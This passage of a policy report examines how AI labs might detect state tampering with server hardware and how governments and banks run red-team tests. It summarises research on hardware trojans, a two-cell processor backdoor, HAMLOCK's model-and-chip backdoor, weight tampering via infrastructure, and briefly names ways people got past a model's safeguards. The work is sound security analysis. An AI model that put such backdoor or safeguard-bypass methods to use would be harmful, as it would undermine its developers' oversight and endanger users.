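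Electrical tests leave the equipment working, so a lab could use them on every server, but they can miss small changes. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans* puts the detection limit at changes 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design.

On a chip with 1.5 million basic circuits, an attacker would have to change at least about 150 of them before the test was likely to detect the tampering.

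Researchers are trying to make such tests practical for large numbers of devices. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) argues for measuring power from outside the device, which doesn't require the design files that buyers seldom have. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) cites an experiment that used radio waves to detect tampering inside a running server. A lab could use radio monitoring to detect changes made after a server is installed, but the server would have to be clean to start with.

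Firmware checks are easy enough to run every day. But a compromised device might report the fingerprint of the clean firmware, and a hacked manufacturer might sign a malicious version, as SolarWinds did with a software update.

### What imaging found, and what it missed

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether imaging a chip can reveal changes to its standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job such as combining two signals. The test used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. A red team made ten changes per chip, adding four cells and replacing six. A blue team then had to find the changes without knowing where they were.

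Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the red team altered the design files because nobody could alter the finished chips. The blue team still had to find where the chips differed from the design files.

| Chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
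| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the most advanced chip, where the team found only half of the replaced cells. It also raised 517 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 was real. Someone would have to examine each alarm, and dust on a chip can look like tampering.

Imaging took between 23 and 53 hours per chip and covered only tiny areas. The 28 nm chip took about 36 hours for just under one square millimetre. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, covers 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at that speed would need about three and a half years to image it. Faster microscopes exist, but the H100 has much smaller features, which are harder to photograph.

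In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with a better method and found all 40 changes. They then considered a cleverer attacker, who could choose a replacement that looks like the original instead of choosing changes at random, as the red team had.

The researchers found such pairs on all four chips. The two cells in a pair often give opposite outputs, so swapping them reverses a decision. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs looked identical by the researchers' measure, which compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell. If the connections really are in the same places, a sharper image would not help much.

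Dorschel and colleagues used these pairs to design a back door for Ibex, a small open-source processor. In the 28 nm version, swapping two cells made the processor run every program with the highest privileges, so any program could read protected secrets. They didn't manufacture the chip, and ordinary use might have exposed this crude back door. Still, an electrical test might need about 150 changed cells to detect tampering, far more than the two swapped here.

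A chip's designer can address this by avoiding the nine confusing cell types, which made the 28 nm chip only 0.013% larger when tested. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would look different from the cells they replaced. Only the designer can make this change, so a lab that buys its chips would have to ask the supplier to do it.

An attacker at the foundry could also leave the visible shapes alone and change the dopants, the chemicals that control how silicon conducts electricity. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* how this could weaken a random-number generator. The attacker could cut the number of possible values from 2^128 to about four billion, few enough to try them all, while the generator's output still passed standard tests.

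Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that electron or ion-beam microscopes could distinguish the dopants on a specially made chip, although Becker and colleagues had assumed that imaging would not reveal the change. However, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that photographing the relevant layer costs 16 times as much as photographing a layer of metal wiring, and calls the method extremely difficult for large, advanced chips.

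### Tampering with AI hardware

Recent research on AI chips has focused more on sabotage than on theft. In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026), the imagined attacker makes the chip's arithmetic circuits wear out early, so the chip passes its tests when new and starts making errors later. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits a back door between the model and the chip, so that the model looks clean until it runs on the altered hardware. *HAMLOCK* covers chips for small devices and explicitly excludes the GPUs that labs use in data centres, so it is only indirect evidence about a lab's risk.

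In October 2026, Nvidia and Eclypsium, a company that sells hardware and firmware security, gave a demonstration that was closer to a lab's situation. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), it showed how compromised infrastructure could change a model's behaviour without ordinary security tools detecting it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reported that compromising any one hardware component could let an attacker change the weights. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result, but Nvidia has less reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of AI servers.

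Altered hardware could also help someone steal a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes an attack in which someone with physical access to a GPU reads the unencrypted traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server and extracts the whole model. An implant in the same place might let an attacker do this without visiting the server.

### How many servers to inspect

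Suppose that a state has altered 5 of a lab's 10,000 servers, and that the lab inspects 500 at random with a method that never makes mistakes. If *f* is the fraction inspected and *m* is the number altered, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

If five of a lab's 10,000 servers have been tampered with and the lab inspects 500 at random, it has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of inspecting at least one of the five. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to inspect about 4,500 servers, or 45%. It could do this with firmware checks, but not with a method that destroys the chips.

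Real inspections make mistakes. If each one has a 50% chance of spotting an altered server, inspecting 500 servers finds at least one altered server about 12% of the time. If 1% of clean servers also raise a false alarm, the lab will have about five false alarms to investigate, while the sample contains only 0.25 altered servers on average.

The same arithmetic applies to Supermicro's "representative sample". A clean result from a decent sample is good evidence against tampering with a large share of the boards, but much weaker evidence against tampering with a few boards meant for chosen customers.

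A lab can do better than choosing servers to inspect at random. If 200 servers hold the weights, it should inspect all 200 before spending money on the others. An altered server elsewhere could still give an attacker a foothold, but the lab's other defences would have a chance to stop the attack.

### Planting altered servers

A lab can find out whether its inspections work by having a red team plant harmless altered units in its deliveries. No lab has published such an exercise. It might go as follows:

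1. The lab orders servers in the usual way. One or two senior people know about the test, and the receiving and installation staff don't.
2. The testers take some of the servers to a workshop. They add a component to one board, swap a network card in another server and load marked but harmless firmware on a third. They open and reseal a few more without changing anything.
3. They give a sealed list of serial numbers to someone outside the lab's security team, and the servers continue to the data centre.
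4. The lab records who noticed each alteration, when, and what they did next. Staff who find one altered server should isolate it and search for others.
5. At the end, the testers recover every unit and check that it contains only what they put there.

The resealed but unaltered servers show whether staff notice the alterations or only the damaged packaging. The testers should also count false alarms, since a team that rejects every tenth server would find some of the altered ones by chance.

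Making the changes harmless limits what testers can learn. If they glue a dead component to a board, they learn only whether somebody visually inspects the board. To test electrical measurements, the component has to affect the circuit. To test firmware checks properly, the testers may need the manufacturer to sign their altered version, because an unsigned version shows only whether the server rejects unsigned firmware.

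A test with only a few planted units also provides limited evidence. A lab that would find only 55% of such alterations in the long run still has a 5% chance of finding all five in a five-unit test. With 20 planted units, a lab that would find 86% has about the same chance of a perfect score. Both figures apply only to the kinds of alteration the testers tried.

In a cheaper version of the test, based on the trick that Puschner and colleagues used, the testers could leave the servers alone and secretly change a few serial numbers or firmware fingerprints in the lab's records. Staff who actually compare deliveries with the records should notice. This would not show whether they could find an implant that left the serial numbers and fingerprints unchanged.

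A lab should also test what happens if inspection fails. Thiergart argued in 2025 that there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so labs would need other controls. Testers could repeat the simulated insider theft, but start with control of one server, as if it had arrived with an implant. At one megabit per second, sending out a terabyte would take about 93 days, which gives the lab time to notice. Sending out a password or encryption key would take a fraction of a second, so the testers should try to steal those too.

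### Who could run it, and who must agree

A private firm with a good electronics workshop could run most of this exercise, and the lab can authorise it for servers it owns and has already received. The simplest arrangement is to deliver the order to a warehouse the lab controls and have the firm alter the servers there. The firm should not sell the inspection system being tested.

Testing the shipment itself requires permission from more parties. The servers may still belong to the manufacturer until delivery, and a carrier that finds strangers opening its cargo will probably call the police. If the servers cross a border, customs officials may have to agree too. A cloud company that hosts the lab's models must consent and keep the altered servers away from other customers.

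The manufacturer could make the test more realistic by building the altered units on its own production line, with genuine seals and correctly signed firmware, but it may hesitate to help produce evidence that its customers can't detect tampering. An intelligence agency probably has more practice at tampering with hardware than any private firm, but it may not want to teach a lab to detect methods it uses itself.

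A private firm could not reproduce a secret interception, even with everyone's consent. The carrier and manufacturer would know about the exercise, so it would not show whether a spy could get past them or force them to help. Only a state could test that, and a friendly state would need legal authority to test companies that had not agreed.

Private testers are least able to imitate a state attacker when the tampering happens at the foundry, because making altered chips would require the foundry's help and a great deal of money. Google, which designs its own AI chips, could instead change a copy of the layout and ask inspectors to find where the chip differs from it, as Puschner and colleagues did. A lab that buys its chips from Nvidia doesn't normally have the layout, so Nvidia would have to run that test.

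## Can governments equip private testers to imitate states?

A government that doesn't want to run test attacks on an AI lab itself could help a private firm run them better. It could tell the testers how foreign spies work, vouch for their skill and make it harder for the lab to suppress the results. British financial regulators have supervised tests roughly like this since 2014. The American military certifies its own red teams, which can include contractors.

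### A test of a British bank

In the British scheme, CBEST, private companies attack a bank or other important financial firm under its regulators' supervision. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a 2024 guide for firms taking part, a test takes 9 to 12 months on average. It goes roughly like this:

1. Scoping and hiring take about six weeks. The regulator identifies the services whose failure would do the most harm. The bank proposes the computer systems behind each one, and the two agree on what the testers should try to do, such as copying data or putting a system out of action. The bank then hires accredited companies, one to study its likely attackers and one to attack it.
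2. The study of attackers, called threat intelligence, takes about ten weeks. The company looks for weak points that an outsider could discover, and writes attack scenarios based on real cases. It always has to consider a malicious insider and a compromised supplier. Everyone involved then goes through the scenarios at a three-hour workshop.
3. The attack and the review after it take about 14 weeks. The testers attack the live systems that the bank relies on, unless there are legal or ethical reasons not to. If they get stuck, the bank can help them past an obstacle so that they have time to test what lies behind it. The bank can halt the attack if something might break.
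4. At the review, the testers show the bank and the regulator how far they got. They also estimate what they could have done with more time and money.
5. The bank and the regulator take about four weeks to agree on a repair plan. The regulator then follows the repairs, often for another 6 to 12 months.

During the attack, only a small control group at the bank knows about the test, and the security staff who should catch the testers do not. The control group removes names, server addresses and similar details from the reports before the regulator sees them. But the regulator can ask for every draft, so it may notice if a serious finding becomes milder in the final version. The testers also score how well the bank detected and responded to them, and the bank can't vet those scores first. Other firms and the public see only an anonymous summary of the year's tests.

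The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has excluded a vulnerable system, warned its defenders about the test or pressed for a less critical report. This is a big improvement on a private contract, where a tester may have nobody to complain to except the client.

The scheme gives testers less help from the state than its purpose might suggest. The state mainly supplies accreditation and a supervisor with power over the bank. A private company produces the threat intelligence. Britain's NCSC has privileged information about current attacks, but it sends its warnings to the bank to help with defence. Testers get no special immunity either, so they could break the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking, if they attack any system without permission.

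### What the latest tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) pools the findings of 13 tests. The testers most often played highly capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They exploited unpatched computers, passwords that staff had left in spreadsheets or open folders, and help desks that didn't properly check who was calling. Some firms hadn't separated their software development systems from the ones they used to serve customers. The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test.

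The Bank says its most capable class of attacker uses zero-days and custom-made malware, but none of the weaknesses it lists required a zero-day to exploit. These findings are strong evidence that many important organisations have basic weaknesses. Like the results of CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercise, they provide little evidence of how the testers would do against a well-defended lab.

Pooling protects the banks, but the Bank doesn't say at how many of the 13 firms the testers reached their main targets, which is what an outsider most wants to know. For AI labs, that number would be useful even if the labs weren't named. If testers had reached the weights at four labs out of five, the public would have a rough estimate of *p*, the chance that a given lab has a route a state could use.

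Anonymity would be harder to keep, though, because five labs would have almost no peers they could be mistaken for, while thirteen financial firms could be any of the banks, insurers and asset managers in Britain. The regulators were cautious at first. Before 2023 they shared the findings only with firms that had taken part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023).

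### Compulsory tests in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires many large financial firms to undergo similar tests. DORA's Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), sets the default interval between tests at three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. They follow TIBER-EU, an older framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) maintains and that authorities can use as a handbook.

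| | CBEST | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test | Firms the regulators choose, including some after an incident, and volunteers | Systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories, and the largest payment firms, exchanges and insurers, unless the authority exempts them |
| How often | When the regulators ask | At least every three years, though the authority can change this |
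| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including the review | At least 12 weeks |
| Result | Repair plan | Repair plan and an official attestation |

DORA requires a red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier tests, and their firm needs five references and insurance against negligence. So a team of three with nine years' combined experience could qualify, whereas RAND's OC4 operation involves 100 people. The rules exclude beginners, but meeting them doesn't show that a team can imitate a state.

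Some firms may use their own employees as testers, with the authority's approval, but must hire outsiders for every third test. If tests happen every three years, outsiders might attack such a firm only once in nine years. This rule would suit AI labs poorly, because the public already has to rely on the labs' own accounts.

The Commission strongly encourages authorities to have tests overseen by officials who aren't supervising the same firm at the time. This is a better rule to copy, because a lab might be more willing to let testers attack its weakest systems if the official watching won't also decide whether to punish it.

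A TIBER-EU attestation confirms only that a firm took a test that met the rules. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that the tests have no pass or fail, because their purpose is to help firms improve. If a lab announced that it had an attestation, the public would learn that it had let testers attack it properly, which is useful, but not whether the testers had managed to copy everything.

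In November 2025 the ECB adopted TIBER-EU for its compulsory tests of the large banks it supervises, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). But authorities can use the framework in any sector, so a European government could offer a TIBER-EU test to an AI company without inventing a new method.

### Who vouches for the testers

The Bank of England accredits companies for CBEST with the help of CREST, a professional body for security firms. The companies must follow CREST's code of conduct and employ people who have passed its exams, including one for managers of simulated attacks and another for specialists. These people sign off the main stages of the work. CREST publishes a list of approved companies, which banks can check before hiring one.

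The US defence department (DoD 2024) describes a stricter system for the red teams that test military networks. The NSA evaluates how well a team can imitate an adversary without causing damage. Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, then accredits the team to work across the department's networks. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign hackers' methods, partly from intercepted communications, and sends its findings to the heads of the red teams, whereas testers of British banks get nothing comparable under CBEST.

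*Coast Guard cyber team moves up to the big leagues* (Murray, 2024) describes how a team of about ten people, including two contractors, earned this certification. The team first completed four operations, one more than the NSA required, while an Army team observed. In February 2024, NSA examiners spent three and a half days with the team, which had to break into a network, keep its access and move to other systems without getting caught. It qualified the next month, less than three years after the Coast Guard set it up.

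The Pentagon's testing office found that even certified teams could not routinely imitate powers nearly equal to the United States. The Defense Department's inspector general counted only ten accredited teams in September 2019. In 2012 it had found that the teams did not report their results effectively and that the organisations they tested did not effectively fix the weaknesses.

The NSA could still help by measuring the testers' detection rate against real state methods, which no private exam can do. An agency could build a practice network with 20 hidden routes, some copied from real foreign operations, and see how many a private team found. A team that found 6 would have a detection rate of 30% on that network. The agency could publish the score and keep the routes secret. The score would be much more informative than a certificate, though it would cover only the kinds of route the agency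 had thought to include.

Defense Daily's *NSA Accredits Seven Companies In National Cyber Security Program* reports that the NSA accredited seven private companies to help owners of national security systems respond to break-ins. Although responding to an attack takes different skills from carrying one out, the NSA would have some experience to build on.

### Adapting the model to an AI lab

In a CBEST-style test of a lab, a government supervisor would name the most important assets: the model weights, the most valuable research and the training systems. One scenario might begin with access to an employee's laptop, another with a recruited administrator and a third with a malicious update from a supplier. The lab's cloud provider would need a representative in the control group, which CBEST already allows for outside suppliers.

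Secret threat intelligence would probably be the state's most valuable contribution. CBEST's scenarios concentrate on "what is probable rather than theoretically possible", which is sensible when defenders know their attackers well. But RAND's experts thought that most serious state attacks never become public, so a private company will tend to base its scenarios on methods that someone has already detected. An intelligence agency knows about more of these methods, but it too is limited to what it has detected. DORA lets a firm base one scenario on an imagined future threat, and a lab should do the same.

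The testers would need security clearances to receive this intelligence. Some of the lab's staff might need them too, because a team that broke in by a secret method would have to explain the weakness to the engineers who could fix it. If the agency that supplied the intelligence refused to allow this, the weakness would go unfixed.

Legal protection is harder for governments to provide. CBEST works because the testers get permission from whoever controls each system, and a government letter could not replace that permission. A legislature could protect accredited testers from prosecution if they stayed within an approved plan, which might have spared the two Coalfire testers in Iowa months of legal trouble. Letting private employees attack a cloud company that had refused permission would be a much bigger step, and no national law could protect them in every country where a lab has suppliers.

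The state would probably keep its most powerful tools to itself:

- **Zero-days.** An agency that lent one to a private team would risk losing it if the lab's defenders noticed. Giving the testers inside access instead wouldn't show whether the lab's staff would have spotted the break-in.
- **Interception.** A private firm still couldn't tap a phone network, but an agency could describe what it would expect to learn from intercepted calls, and the lab could give the testers similar information.
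- **Recruitment.** The ECB mentions sending people into an organisation "under various guises" to gather intelligence, subject to legal advice. A tester might therefore take a temporary job at a lab, which is closer to spying than anything the labs have described. But the tester still couldn't blackmail a colleague.

A scheme like this could probably test a lab's defences against the hacking in an OC4 operation well, but it would leave out most of what makes an OC5 operation different from an OC4 one.

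A scheme for AI labs would also need to test faster and more often than the banks' schemes, because AI agents are quickly getting better at hacking. A nine-month test could be partly out of date before the review, and testing every three years would miss several generations of models. The lab could keep the long test for its people and suppliers, and have the accredited firm run AI agents against its networks every week between long tests.

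### Would the testers depend on the labs?

Accreditation could make the tester's conflict of interest worse by leaving only a few firms to share a small market. Suppose six labs each take one test a year, and three firms have the skill and clearances to run them. Each firm would run two tests, so offending one lab could cost it half its income from this work. Firms that test banks have more clients to choose from.

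On the other hand, an accredited firm has more to lose by cheating. If, for illustration, keeping a lab as a client is worth $2 million to the firm and its accreditation is worth $20 million, softening a report doesn't pay once the chance of losing the accreditation for it exceeds 10%. The chance of discovery could easily be lower than that. A supervisor who reads the drafts can notice when a finding is removed, but not when the testers chose never to write it down.

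Changing testers would help with this. A new firm may find an old hole, and the lab's records may show that it was there during the previous test. In its 2025 findings, the Bank of England "strongly" encouraged firms to use a different tester each time and said regulators would ask why if they did not. Its reasons were concentration on one provider and the value of different methods, but rotation should also make testers less afraid of losing a client, because they would not expect the next contract. With only three accredited firms, however, each would be back within three years.

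Under CBEST, the bank chooses and hires its testers. An AI scheme could instead have the supervisor choose them and pay them from a fee charged to all the labs. A lab could then not reward a lenient firm with another test, though it could still offer the firm other security work unless the rules banned that too. The firms would depend more on the government, which would be a problem if the government wanted a particular lab to look secure.

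## What do government agencies already test at AI labs?

American and British agencies test what AI models can do, often before the public can use them. An agency can study a model for weeks without learning whether a spy could copy its weights. There is very little public evidence that governments also check the labs' defences, though people may assume they do because officials and journalists tend to call the model tests "security" testing.

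### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does much of the publicly known American testing. In May 2026 it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it evaluate their unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements and had recently renegotiated them. Meta was not among the five companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so it could see what the models would do without them.

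The flaws SecureWorld describes were in a model's safeguards. CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that users could get past the safeguards by claiming a human had already carried out a review, or by substituting characters. Anthropic fixed these flaws, which would have helped someone misuse the model but not steal it.

CAISI came closer to a lab's own systems in 2025, when it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI said CAISI had found two flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could, about half the time, take over the computer the agent was working on and then impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. So CAISI can do some conventional hacking, and at least one lab has let it. But the target was a customer product, and OpenAI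 did not describe any attempt to reach the model weights from it.

CAISI can't demand access to a model, let alone to a lab's servers. It has no permanent basis in law, and a director appointed this year lost the job after four days when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. A lab might hesitate to reveal its worst weaknesses to an agency whose leadership and role can change that quickly.

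### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

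All of this concerns the model. One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but Trump assigned no agency to check whether a lab could prevent such theft. A lab takes on no extra security duties when the NSA designates its model. The order does set cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements for government access, but these seem meant to protect the model while officials have it.

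Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require licences for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the scheme could therefore miss important models if a major developer declined to take part, and warned that 30 days might be too short to identify the risks.

Even a lab that takes part may have had the model for some time before the review. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimated that in early 2026 leading labs' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered, but the institute thought it unclear whether officials would get to test it at that stage. A spy could steal the model during training or as soon as it ended, so a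 review tied to the model's release could come too late to show how badly the lab needed stronger defences.

The order may also make private testers more nervous. Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers without authorisation, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An authorised test is legal, but the order doesn't protect a red team whose AI agent strays into a supplier's network.

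### The memorandum that comes closest

Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) three days later. It is mostly about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster, but one paragraph deals with protecting the labs.

In that paragraph, Trump told the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. They had 120 days, which ended on 3 October. The work was to cover malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a lab's model, and so copies some of its abilities without touching the weights. The partnerships could also include:

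- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint AI red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres.

This list covers some of what the labs' published tests lack. However, the partnerships only "may include" the items on it, so agencies could comply by sharing intelligence without ever attacking anything. Labs can also decline.

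A "joint AI red-team exercise" could mean that government hackers attack a lab's servers, or that they try to make its model give harmful answers. The memorandum defines "AI security" broadly enough to include chips, servers and networks, but it does not define a red-team exercise. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shortens the phrase to "joint red-team exercises", which makes the first meaning seem more likely than the original wording does.

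The memorandum also allows technical support like that given to military suppliers. The NSA has offered smaller suppliers free automated penetration tests, using a private company's software. A lab might learn something useful from such a test, but automated software would be a poor imitation of an OC5 attacker.

The government has more power as a customer. National security agencies must have the AI systems they adopt tested for security, and the memorandum directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A lab that wants their business may therefore have to accept demanding tests of whatever it supplies. But testing the copy of a model that the NSA runs on a classified network would not show how easily someone could steal the copy on the lab's own servers, which may be much less secure.

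Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days. It could contain firmer instructions about testing labs, or nothing about them at all.

CISA, the civilian agency behind the SILENTSHIELD exercise, has no role in the partnerships paragraph. It could still test a lab that asked, but no such test is publicly known. It may also have trouble staffing one. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reported in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the past year and was on its third acting director.

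### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the industry. The signatories were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

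The accord recommends that labs set up strong internal controls, put a dedicated team in charge of them, appoint an external auditor to verify that they work, and form an independent board committee to oversee the team. The controls Deutscher describes track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether they meet safety requirements, and stop them from launching cyberattacks. An auditor could confirm that these controls worked without checking whether a spy could steal the weights. Labs could ask their auditors to check that too, but the labs would choose both the auditor and what it examines. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

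On the same day, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The definition could matter if a later law or contract relies on it, but neither account mentions any new test of the labs.

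Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to chair it. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

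One of the task force's plans could produce evidence about labs' defences. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Comparing reports might reveal that one attacker was targeting several labs. But labs can report only what they notice, so a lab with poor monitoring might report fewer breaches than a better-defended rival.

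### The NSA's part

The NSA has the best-documented role here of any intelligence agency. Its staff are also the most likely to be able to attack a lab as a foreign service would, since breaking into foreign networks is part of the agency's job. The June memorandum names the NSA's AI Security Center as the office for the partnerships with labs.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not say which companies had agreed. Defense One noted that "access" might mean using a model through the company's own service, running it on government computers, or using it to test classified networks. The NSA would not be testing the lab in any of these cases. The agency was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos, both to test the defences of American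 military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The deadline for designing the voluntary review of unreleased models had passed on 1 August, but Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the review was fully running.

Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, wrote there in December that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He also wrote that "the administration" had rejected or pulled back several models. The LessWrong user interstice (2026), who reposted the article in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, attributed those rejections to the NSA, but the article did not say which agency made the decisions.

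The Axios article did not identify the models or explain what legal power the government had used. The June executive order does not authorise compulsory approval, but the government has other powers. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly because users could get round the models' safeguards. It partly lifted the restrictions two weeks later. Officials who can hold up a release could presumably press a lab to accept a realistic attack on its servers before release. The article describes scrutiny of models, and nothing in it suggests that officials have pressed labs to accept such an attack.

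VandeHei also called the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team the top models. That seems too strong, because CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May and its evaluations include red-teaming. The NSA may well be the only federal agency able to test a lab's own defences by attacking them, but VandeHei did not claim that.

In its own statement on 8 December, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the labs to defend against this (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). A 2025 War on the Rocks commentary had judged such targeting only "very likely". The NSA gave no examples, but it is in a much better position to know.

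The statement is the clearest official confirmation so far that the NSA is helping labs against foreign spies. However, the parts that Lotz and The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) quote mention neither a red team nor a test of defences. They could describe the NSA warning labs about particular hackers, helping them vet staff, or attacking their networks with permission. The NSA was also responding to news reports that it had pressed labs to pause cryptography research, so it had a reason to present the relationship as friendly.

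### Britain

AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department, and labs give it access to models voluntarily. Its Zero Energy tests used an imitation network, so they did not measure how well OpenAI protects its own network.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it had let AISI work with unreleased versions of its protections against biological misuse and had received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Labs will evidently show a government agency confidential material even when no law requires it. AISI has not announced a test of the servers that hold the weights, which would be a much bigger step.

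The NCSC could probably imitate a state attacker better, because it belongs to GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. But its public work with the AI industry is mostly advice. It contributed to a voluntary government code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, under which developers should use independent security testers with relevant skills. It also runs CHECK, a scheme that approves private firms to test government systems. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but no public record shows that the NCSC or a firm it chose has carried out a test attack on the lab.

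### The European Union

Unlike the American documents, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

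A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must say which attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The list doesn't name states, so a lab could dispute whether it has to plan for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

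The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, including to check whether a developer is meeting its duties. The Act lets it access the model through its programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording suits examining a model much better than breaking into a data centre, and a lab would probably challenge the Commission if it tried to use this power for a break-in. The Commission has not announced such a test. It might have more success asking a lab for the full reports of its private red teams, which would show who carried out the test attacks and what they were forbidden to try.

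### What is confirmed, reported and unknown

| Agency | Confirmed work | Public evidence of testing a lab's own defences |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models, including unreleased ones | Flaws found in one OpenAI product |
| NSA | Works with labs against foreign spies | None, though the June memorandum allows joint AI red-team exercises |
| CISA | Tests federal agencies, and companies that ask | None |
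| AISI | Tests models and their safeguards | None |
| NCSC | Advises on security and approves private testers | None |
| European Commission | Enforces the EU's cybersecurity duty | None |

The claims that unreleased models received closer scrutiny and that several were rejected come from the Axios report, which cited no documents. Officials have not said publicly whether the NSA's work with the labs includes test attacks on their systems, whether the classified annex requires such attacks, or how the labs did if any took place.

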